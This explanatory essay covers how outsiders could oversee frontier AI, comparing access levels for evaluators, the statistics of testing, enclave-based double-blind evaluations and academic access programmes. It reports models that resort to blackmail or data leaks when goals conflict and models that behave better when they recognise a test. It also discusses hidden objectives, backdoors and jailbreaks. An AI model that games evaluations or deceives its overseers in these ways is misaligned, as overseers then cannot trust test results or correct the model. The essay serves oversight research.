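# Joint oversight of frontier AI by academia and industry: what shared institutions could check and who should hold access

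## The call for joint oversight and the terms it uses

Joint oversight of frontier AI is the proposal that researchers outside the companies building the most capable AI models should help examine those models and judge whether they are safe. *Nature* made the case for it in an unsigned editorial, *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it*, published on 12 December 2024. Noting that companies aim to give machines human-level intelligence, the journal's editors argued that the safest and best results will come when academic and industry scientists oversee the work together. According to Academica's digest, *Academia must be involved in development of AGI*, the editors asked the companies to collaborate with universities, called on governments and research funders to join in, and pointed to university teams already working on relevant questions, including one at the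 Université de Montréal.

"Together" can describe very different arrangements. Whoever sets one up must decide who chooses the examiners, who pays them, what they may see and who can withhold their findings. These choices heavily affect what follows from an examination. They became practical questions in 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

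### The parties

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is the company that trains and runs it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in California, measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, and has sent staff into two developers. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Governments run their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commercial auditors could also serve as evaluators, since Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance.

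Universities are mostly missing from this list. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites three outside bodies for tests of frontier models or for work inside a developer: METR; SecureBio, which studies biological risks; and Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control. None is a university. Academics appear more often as authors of proposals (two of that paper's eight authors list a university affiliation). Nature's pairing of academic and industry scientists is therefore closer to a hope than to a description of current practice.

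The word "independent" also has stricter and looser meanings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, separates first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by its contractors, and third-party evaluation by people with no commercial or contractual ties to it. On a strict reading, an evaluator who signs a developer's access agreement, and perhaps takes its money, is not clearly a third party. In common usage, almost anyone the developer doesn't employ counts as independent.

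### Levels of access

What evaluators can find depends on what the developer gives them access to. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input.

**Black-box access** lets an evaluator only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The evaluator can catch a dangerous answer this way but can seldom explain it. **Grey-box access** adds some inner information or control, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or the ability to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, and it can show whether a model is able to do something it refuses to do. **White-box access** is the ability to inspect and run experiments on the model's weights and activations. **Outside-the-box access** covers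 what surrounds the model, such as training data, logs, documents, code and staff. An evaluator can have it without access to the weights, and needs it to answer any question about how the company behaves.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives white-box access to anyone with enough computing power. The others usually offer structured access, meaning controlled use of a model through an interface without access to its weights.

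According to Charnock and colleagues, most outside tests so far have run on checkpoints through an API. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and an API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Such tests can miss much of what goes wrong in internal deployment, when a developer uses its own models in its own work, often before any public release. The risk there depends on what the company permits its AI agents to do, what it records of their activity and who responds to an alarm. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access close to that of its employees. METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026.

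### The argument for outside examiners

One argument for giving outsiders access is that AI developers hold evidence that outsiders lack. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on what they disclose to the public. On average, the developers scored 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risks and 15% for what happens to their models once people use them. The scores are two years old and rest on the developers' own reports. A newer gap is in access to the models themselves. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that OpenAI's researchers work with models months ahead of the public frontier. If so, a professor who tests the newest released model is studying one that its makers have already moved past.

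The developers also have a commercial interest in the verdict. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the risk with the oil industry. ExxonMobil's own researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. A Stanford engineer warned an internal task force of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the climate risk. These cases show that a company can know one thing and publish another for years, though they do not prove that AI developers conceal findings. Independent checks are also harder for AI. University scientists could reach the same climate projections on their own because anyone can measure the atmosphere, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased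 model without the developer's permission.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies alone, even if wholly candid, cannot fully understand a technology that spreads this fast. They credit third-party evaluation with three strengths. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs or contracts for the purpose. These people come from many countries, institutions and disciplines, so they notice harms that a developer's staff would overlook. They are also independent, with no commercial tie that might soften their findings.

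However, the three strengths do not all belong to the same people. The thousands are people who can use a released model, mostly with black-box access, and many of them lack clear permission to test it because developers' terms of service often forbid such research. This has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith researchers will not be sued or lose their accounts for testing a system. Far fewer people have deeper access, and their range of expertise is narrower. METR's first embedded assessment, for example, was the work of one staff member. Evaluators with deep access can still be independent, but this depends on their contract, above all on whether it gives them a publication right, meaning the right to publish findings without the developer's approval. The California argument therefore supports wide access to released models quite directly. For deep access, it establishes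 that someone other than the developer is needed, but not who that should be.

Bommasani and colleagues expect developers to benefit too. Verified safety practices could lower a company's exposure to lawsuits, and public comparison could push rivals to improve. The oil industry's record gives some reason to doubt that this prediction would come true without compulsion.

### What developers and sceptics object

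Developers object most to the risk that an outsider who sees weights, training methods or product plans could leak these secrets or take them to a competitor in their next job. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators on site will come across more sensitive material than those who work remotely, sometimes by accident. They propose supervision, physical separation from unrelated work, limits on what leaves the building, vetting, and cooling-off periods written into contracts. They also argue that a company can control its most sensitive systems more tightly when evaluators work in an office than when they connect remotely. Banks and nuclear plants can provide evidence about these risks, since government examiners have long worked there among confidential records. Their experience can also help show whether working on site leads to capture, in which overseers gradually adopt the interests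 or outlook of those they oversee.

Misuse is a separate concern. A report that explains how to defeat a safeguard is useful to attackers until the developer fixes the weakness, and a researcher with privileged access may use that access for another purpose. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that general descriptions of a risk can be published immediately, while details of a specific weakness go first to those who can fix it. Redaction, the removal of specified information from a report before publication, can also limit misuse, but a developer can abuse it to hide information that is merely embarrassing. Academic access to social media data is the most relevant precedent for this concern, because platforms cited user protection when they restricted what researchers could see.

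Examinations also take money and staff time, and may delay other work. Charnock and colleagues would reduce the burden with standard contracts and a liaison officer in each company. Those measures don't cover the larger expense, which is the evaluators' own salaries and computing. If the developer pays for these, the evaluator has a conflict of interest, meaning a tie, financial or otherwise, that gives an evaluator a reason to favour the company being examined. The industries concerned funded much of the research on air pollution and tobacco, and that funding turned out very differently in the two fields.

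Contracts also can't fix the shortage of qualified people outside the companies. Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, because the people who best understood the hazards were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. The oversight committees of that period are the closest precedent for recruiting examiners from the profession they examine.

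Another objection comes from developers, who fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties that damage their reputation or expose them to legal liability. Finding improprieties is much of the purpose of scrutiny, so this is hard to count as an argument against it. Some scholars fear instead that disclosure will change nothing, and warn of "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues concede that openness alone does not guarantee accountability or redress. They also firmly believe, but do not measure, that the industry's norms are still so immature that companies could disclose much more with little or no harm to security or trade secrets.

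### Why universities are weak partners at present

Pay and computing power partly explain the shortage of outside experts. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while those of the top academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left universities for good published 65% fewer papers a year on average and took out far more patents.

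These series end in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The study also counts any employer other than a college or university as "industry", so its figures for researchers leaving universities for industry would include those who went to non-profit evaluators as well as those who went to AI developers.

Later counts suggest that the drift has continued. *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* reports that industry and academia each took about 41% of new US PhD graduates in AI in 2011, and that by 2022 industry took 70.7% and academia 20.0%. In July 2026 The Atlantic identified more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. De Agostini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, reports that this is probably an undercount. The professors include philosophers, physicists and economists as well as computer scientists.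 Chandar and Frazier, who chose to stay at Stanford and the University of Texas, call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower" and warn that society may lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build.

Many of the professors are formally on leave, so in principle they could return and teach what no outsider knows. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, according to a report by The Information that Zhang Yaqi cites in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Part-time posts, which once let professors keep a university chair while working for a company, may be growing rarer, though professors who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about this.

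Researchers who stay in universities lack computing power. The largest academic computing commitment in US history is a $457 million facility at the University of Texas at Austin, spread over ten years. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the big cloud companies spends about as much within weeks. Model output reflects this gap. *The New Gravity* counts 51 notable models from industry in 2023, 15 from academia and 21 from the two jointly. By 2025 industry's share had passed 90%. But university researchers have kept much more of their ability to study frontier models than of their ability to build them. Universities remained the leading source of highly cited AI research, and Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI papers had risen only from 27% to 32% over two decades.

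Whether academics are independent is a harder question. Stephen Casper of Harvard, who co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, told the Washington Post that just knowing companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and recommend. He said most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic. The same article, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), quotes Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic. Carson said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish, but he did not name the companies. Both accounts are anecdotal. If Casper is right, though, a university post does not by itself provide the independence that the California argument relies on, because academics who hope for a company job have a conflict of interest that funding disclosures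 do not record.

Universities cannot outbid companies on salary, and the essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* on Schneier on Security urges them not to try. But the professors who leave also want computing power and data that they cannot get on campus. Giving professors access to frontier models without a company contract would remove one reason to leave, and more people qualified to examine those models would remain outside the companies.

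## What outsiders can test at each level of access

Qualified people who stay outside the companies still need access to the models, and in 2023 most academics had little. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, recorded how researchers accessed the models studied in 66 AI safety papers. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 used the firm's own models. Of the 18 academic papers, 10 used openly released models, five used an API and only one used a model built in-house. The sample overstates industry's share of the research because Bucknall and Trager started from papers by five AI organizations and added papers that cited them, but this does not explain the difference in access.

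Of 12 researchers interviewed, seven, all based mainly in universities, said poor access could determine whether they took on a project at all. Eight complained of missing information about the models. One author had published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed a particular training method, then learned that the developer had not used it.

Researchers who measured what models can do could manage by sending inputs and reading outputs, preferably with some fine-tuning as well, while those who studied how models work inside needed, in one interviewee's words, "everything". A few months later, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that most outside auditors of leading models then had too little access to support the conclusions people wanted from them.

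### Black-box access

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can still show that it has a dangerous ability. If the model produces one working cyberattack in a test, nobody needs to inspect its weights to confirm that it can. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, criticize heavy reliance on these tests but accept them for this purpose and for measuring bias or robustness. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited.

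How much an evaluator learns depends on which version of the model the developer supplies. The released product usually refuses dangerous requests and often has filters on its inputs and outputs, so an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it refused. The developer can instead supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and can switch off the filters. It can also show the evaluator the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes all of this as black-box access, so two evaluators who both had "black-box access" may have been able to test very different things.

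Showing that a model will *not* do something is much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in n independent runs. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

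At $0.50 a run, an evaluator with $1,000 can afford 2,000 runs. If none shows the behaviour, the upper bound on its rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the true rate is one in 20,000, the evaluator has only about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, yet a system making 10 million runs a day would produce it about 500 times daily. Ruling out rarer behaviour costs proportionately more.

| Rate to rule out (invented example) | Clean runs needed | Cost at $0.50 a run | Daily cases at that rate in 10 million runs |
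|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (about 1 in 667) | 2,000 | $1,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | $30,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $1.5 million | 10 |

Even these bounds hold only if the test prompts resemble real use and the evaluator recognizes misbehaviour. In practice, evaluators usually search for prompts that are likely to cause a failure instead of sampling at random. This finds far more problems for the same money, but a search that finds none gives no upper bound, because the prompts are no longer a sample of ordinary use. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

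Short deadlines further limit what outside evaluators can test. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with a week tend to reuse existing tools and usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

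Black-box access carries a relatively small risk of theft, though a competitor can cheaply improve its own model by training it on the outputs of a better one. A helpful-only version is more dangerous because a malicious evaluator could use it to prepare a real attack.

### When a model recognizes the test

The 3/n calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

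Some evidence suggests this is a practical problem. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models distinguished test settings from real ones. Apollo Research raised the same concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low deception rates in tests might have reflected awareness of being tested rather than honesty.

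The usual comparison is with Volkswagen, which put software in some of its cars that detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the case as a warning about AI developers, who usually know when outsiders are testing a model and keep control of it throughout. Evaluation awareness, a model's own ability to recognize a test, is harder to police because no one at the company has to cheat.

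Suppose the model in the invented example recognizes 90% of the test runs and behaves well in all of them. Only the other 200 of the 2,000 runs are then informative, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to 1.5%. If the model recognizes every run, the test gives no bound. The evaluator cannot tell from the outputs how many runs the model recognized. The chain of thought sometimes helps, if the model writes that it suspects a test, but the absence of such a statement does not show that the model failed to recognize the test.

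Seth and Sankarapu take the argument further. No amount of behavioural testing can establish that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They also argue that many of the 21 laws, frameworks and similar instruments they inventoried presume evidence that behavioural testing cannot provide. This second claim is less certain, since they had to judge for themselves what access each text implies and what access evaluators should be expected to get, but the first does not depend on it.

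Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model demonstrates a dangerous ability despite recognizing the test, it has the ability.

### Grey-box access

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can estimate how likely some rare events are without waiting for them to happen. A model produces text one token at a time, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The evaluator can therefore calculate from a single query that the model would give a chosen answer, for example, once in 20,000 attempts. This works for short answers that the evaluator can specify in advance, but it is much less useful for an AI agent's long task, where harm could take too many forms to list.

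Training a model to refuse often leaves dangerous abilities in place, and fine-tuning can expose them. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples removed a model's safety measures almost entirely. An evaluator who does the same learns what an attacker could get from the model if its weights leaked or if the developer sold fine-tuning as a service. If fine-tuning doesn't bring out an ability, however, the evaluator still has to work out whether the model lacks it or the fine-tuning was poor.

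Researchers disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box unless the evaluator can also redefine the quantity that training minimizes. Anyone who reports "grey-box access" should therefore specify exactly what the evaluator could do.

Greater access also creates risks for the developer. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out the width of a closed model's internal layers, which companies treat as a trade secret. Evaluators who fine-tune a model also end up with harmful training examples and a version of the model with weaker safeguards.

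Still, developers have provided most of this before. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, along with the classifiers' scores and lists of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues conclude that grey-box access with substantial supporting information is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. These precedents support that conclusion, but they come from different models and years, so they don't show that any one evaluator has received all of this access together.

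### White-box access

An evaluator with white-box access can search for failures systematically. Gradients show how a small change to an input or to the model would alter the output, and a program can use them to search step by step for an input that makes the model fail. That input is often gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Evaluators without this access can partly make up for it, because attacks sometimes transfer from one model to another. Casper and colleagues note that researchers computed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using openly released models. White-box access also lets an evaluator alter a model's activations directly, which can expose failures before anyone has found an input that causes them.

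Auditors can also use activations to test for properties that outputs can't settle. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can do no more than collect conversations in which the model didn't pander. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, so it is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them. This would be stronger evidence than a collection of innocuous conversations, though a poor classifier would also fail.

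Seth and Sankarapu cite a more direct test, in which researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect strategic deception. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. This result is impressive, but it comes from scenarios whose answers the researchers had already labelled, and nobody can label examples of a hidden objective that nobody has found. A 1% false-alarm rate would also produce about 100,000 daily false alarms in a system that runs 10 million times a day. In another experiment, teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a model's planted objective than a team denied access to the training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data.

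Interpretability research has progressed more slowly than many had hoped. One researcher Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 was fairly confident that no line of this research could yet support confident claims about safety. Three years later, Seth and Sankarapu still judge the methods too immature to support such claims on their own, and report that some of the more elaborate ones have done worse than simple probes. White-box access currently gives evaluators stronger attacks and some evidence about hidden properties, but it doesn't let them certify that a model has none.

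The developer risks more at this level than at either of the shallower ones. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. A determined evaluator who has access to activations and gradients but not the weights may still be able to reconstruct parts of the weights.

Outside evaluators rarely get white-box access to closed models, meaning access to internals such as weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods on these models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators receive weights for high-stakes tests, which seems to contradict this. But they add that these evaluators tend to have close relationships with the developer, and give its employees as an example.

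### Outside-the-box access

An evaluator needs outside-the-box access to determine whether a company found a fault and released the model anyway, whether its safeguards were running, and whether the public received the same version that outsiders tested. Even complete access to the weights would not be enough.

Background information can also change how a test result should be interpreted. GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams, looked like a sign of general reasoning. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it looks less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, and people have posted TikZ animals online. Only someone who can inspect the data can check how many it contains. Where developers have made training data public, outside auditors have found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

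Developers' own test results are also useful because they show evaluators what the company has not tested. So far, evaluators have sometimes received only assurances instead. OpenAI, for example, gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is better than nothing, but METR had to trust OpenAI on the point that an outside evaluation is meant to check.

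Logs are perhaps the most valuable item. In the invented example, the evaluator's 2,000 test runs would contain on average 0.1 bad cases, while a single day's logs, with 10 million records, would contain about 500. No one can read that many records, so the evaluator needs a filter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an automated filter catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags one good run in every 1,000. It would flag about 400 bad runs and 10,000 good ones. A reviewer who read 200 of the flagged records at random would find on average about eight bad runs, enough to show that the problem exists and to begin studying it. The prompts would also come from real use, so evaluation awareness would matter much less. If the logs come from internal deployment, evaluators could find the problem before the model's public release.

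Logs record only what has already happened, and a filter finds only what its designer thought to look for. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", which presumably leaves little to search. Evaluators also need direct access to the full set of logs, or some other proof that nothing has been left out, because otherwise the company decides which records they see.

Charnock and colleagues warn against trading one kind of access for another. An evaluator who has read the whole training set but can only query the model will still struggle to find a backdoor, and an evaluator with only a week to read will get little use out of a large set of documents.

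This access exposes trade secrets that developers fear losing to rivals. It can also expose private information or evidence for a copyright claim in the training data, and users' conversations in the logs. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier company had given evaluators more than general facts about its training data, such as which topics it had excluded.

### Opening models without giving them away

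One way to reduce these risks is to give trusted researchers more structured access than ordinary users get. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would offer them token probabilities, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and continued access to old versions after new releases. Casper and colleagues would let evaluators run almost any white-box test through an interface, provided they could not copy the model's parameters. Under a related proposal, evaluators would write their tests against a mock model, and the developer would then run them on the real one. Some parts of the research API already exist, such as remote fine-tuning, and companies' credit programmes make ordinary use cheaper for researchers, but an interface that gives outsiders access to a frontier model's activations is still a proposal.

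Evaluators can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, using machines that cannot send data out. Other industries do this routinely, and METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI shows that AI companies will admit outsiders to their offices. On-site access suits occasional, intensive examinations better than routine ones. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler procedures and technical infrastructure that can serve many evaluators.

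Both arrangements depend on the people involved. Developers can vet evaluators, bind them by contract, give them accounts that expire, and record which files they open. Casper and colleagues suspect that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. That is plausible, but a company has more control over its staff than over visitors, and Casper and colleagues doubt that developers could hold visitors to the same discipline without outside legal rules. The London defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) has proposed a framework for arranging such access to closed models.

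All these precautions protect the developer, but evaluators also need to protect their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they can end up in its training data, by accident or on purpose, and the next model's score will mean little. Questions about biological or cyber weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. When evaluators work through a developer's API, they send their questions to the developer in readable form and have to trust its promise not to keep them. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

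Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner requires from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the corresponding sets for the evaluator. The problem is mutual when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. A model's activations fall in the first overlap because the owner wants to hide them and the evaluator wants to see them. The evaluator's questions can fall in the second because the evaluator may want to hide them, while the owner may insist on watching the test to make sure the evaluator is not misusing the model.

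There is a reasonable case for letting the developer watch. After ARC, METR's predecessor, examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more if it had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide most of that help by giving evaluators more information about the model, without learning what the test contains. They also note that evaluators have little power to insist on privacy while testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part.

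They consider three possible solutions: a trusted intermediary who sees everything, cryptographic proofs, and protected hardware. The first two remain proposals for this purpose, but the third has been tried on a commercial model. It uses a secure enclave, in which the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. Each party sends nothing until this fingerprint matches that of software it has inspected or otherwise trusts.

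In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the enclave and pays for it, which lets that party switch it off but gives it no other privilege. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. Nothing runs until both have approved. Either side can hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator receives the overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

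The UK institute and Anthropic took part in a 2024 trial of an earlier version, which used only GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Because the model and the data were public, the trial did not show that companies would trust the method with real secrets, as *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. That paper is by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had trusted the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to look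 for harmful content in a Singaporean context.

This is a real advance, with some qualifications. Flash Lite is a small, inexpensive model, so the pilot did not put a company's most valuable weights at risk. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Trask and colleagues also accept that an enclave still requires trust, because a cloud provider and a chip maker acting together could defeat it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under examination, so the evaluators' secrecy depended on the chip makers not helping Google. Evaluators would also want proof that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses, but Bucknall and colleagues expect cryptographic guarantees of this only in the longer term.

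A double-blind test of this sort also does not give evaluators deeper access to the model. The evaluators in the pilot still saw only the model's output, and although the questions were hidden from Google, Gemini was still exposed to signs that it was being tested. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a system that would let evaluators record and alter a model's activations inside an enclave while controlling what data leaves it. Tinfoil (2026), whose enclave platform the project uses, has described the design, but no developer is yet known to have tried it on a closed frontier model.

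## University researchers as users of released models

Most academics have none of these special arrangements. They reach frontier models through the same websites and APIs as any customer, and sometimes a developer pays the bill. Developers offer this help both to researchers who use a model for science, such as a biologist analysing genetic data, and to researchers who examine the model itself, such as a computer scientist measuring how often it gives dangerous advice. Only the computer scientist's work contributes directly to oversight, although the biologist may also notice faults.

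### Research credits and free accounts

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months, for work on the risks of AI, its responsible use and its effects on society, according to the application page. The amount was the same in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers. Academics, other research organizations and non-profits can apply, and OpenAI especially encourages researchers with little money to do so. It reviews applications four times a year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants then wait another four to six weeks, so someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months.

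A grant of $1,000 would pay for the 2,000 test runs in the earlier invented example. The credits buy only black-box access, or a little more where the API offers it, and only to models that are already public. OpenAI's suggested topics include how models work mechanistically, but its API doesn't show activations, so a researcher on that topic would have to do much of the work on an openly released model.

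Anthropic's terms are similar. Its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) promises successful applicants $1,000 in credits, and occasionally more, for research on safety and alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend). Anthropic decides which topics have priority. The programme doesn't cover fine-tuning and excludes unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for "a very limited number" of partners who test before release. The company receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and does not explain its rejections. Researchers can separately request certain retired models at the normal price, which helps those who need to repeat old experiments.

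The Future of Life Institute found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI. Google DeepMind supplied many mentors to MATS, an independent training programme for safety researchers, but the institute listed no credits from the company. These findings are more than a year old, and some companies may have started programmes since.

Developers are more generous to scientists who use their models as tools. Anthropic's AI for Science programme grants up to $20,000 in credits over six months, mainly for biology and the life sciences. The credits are for scientific projects rather than model testing. In the invented example, $20,000 would buy 40,000 test runs and lower the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour from 0.15% to 0.0075%.

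OpenAI's largest academic programme is also for doing science. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (July 2026) announced free accounts for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers through 2027. Applicants had to belong to a university with high research activity and describe their intended scientific use. OpenAI suggested uses such as protein modelling, literature reviews and grant applications. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues. A comparable ChatGPT Pro subscription cost $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, more than twice the largest grant for studying the models.

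By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery. In November the company raised its target to 200,000 people but offered less to each new recipient. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, the next round would provide 50,000 grants, first come, first served, each giving a researcher and up to two collaborators ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than Pro.

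| Programme | Purpose | What a successful applicant receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Studying AI's risks and social effects | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment research | Usually $1,000 in API credits |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientific research, especially in biology | Up to $20,000 in API credits for six months |
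| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, July 2026 terms | Science, mathematics and engineering | ChatGPT with Pro-level limits for up to five people |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November 2026 terms | Academic research | ChatGPT Plus for up to three people |

The free accounts are poorly suited to systematic testing. The New Indian Express article *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers* reports that they include no API credits, and researchers normally need an API to send thousands of prompts automatically and record the answers. ChatGPT also adds its own instructions and filters to the model, which makes the results harder to interpret. A political scientist could still use an account to try a few hundred questions by hand, though the programme wasn't designed for this.

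International Business Times UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists* reports a harsher view from critics it doesn't name, that the programme is a way to make a generation of scientists dependent on one company's tools. Even so, free access could create a conflict of interest. A department that relies on a developer's accounts for its daily work has a reason not to want its members to publish embarrassing findings about that developer.

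### How terms of service deter testing

Anyone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to ask it for things it shouldn't provide. Developers' usage policies forbid many such requests, and their terms of service let them close the account of anyone who breaks the policy, or take that person to court. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that these rules discourage good-faith research along with abuse. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They reported that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

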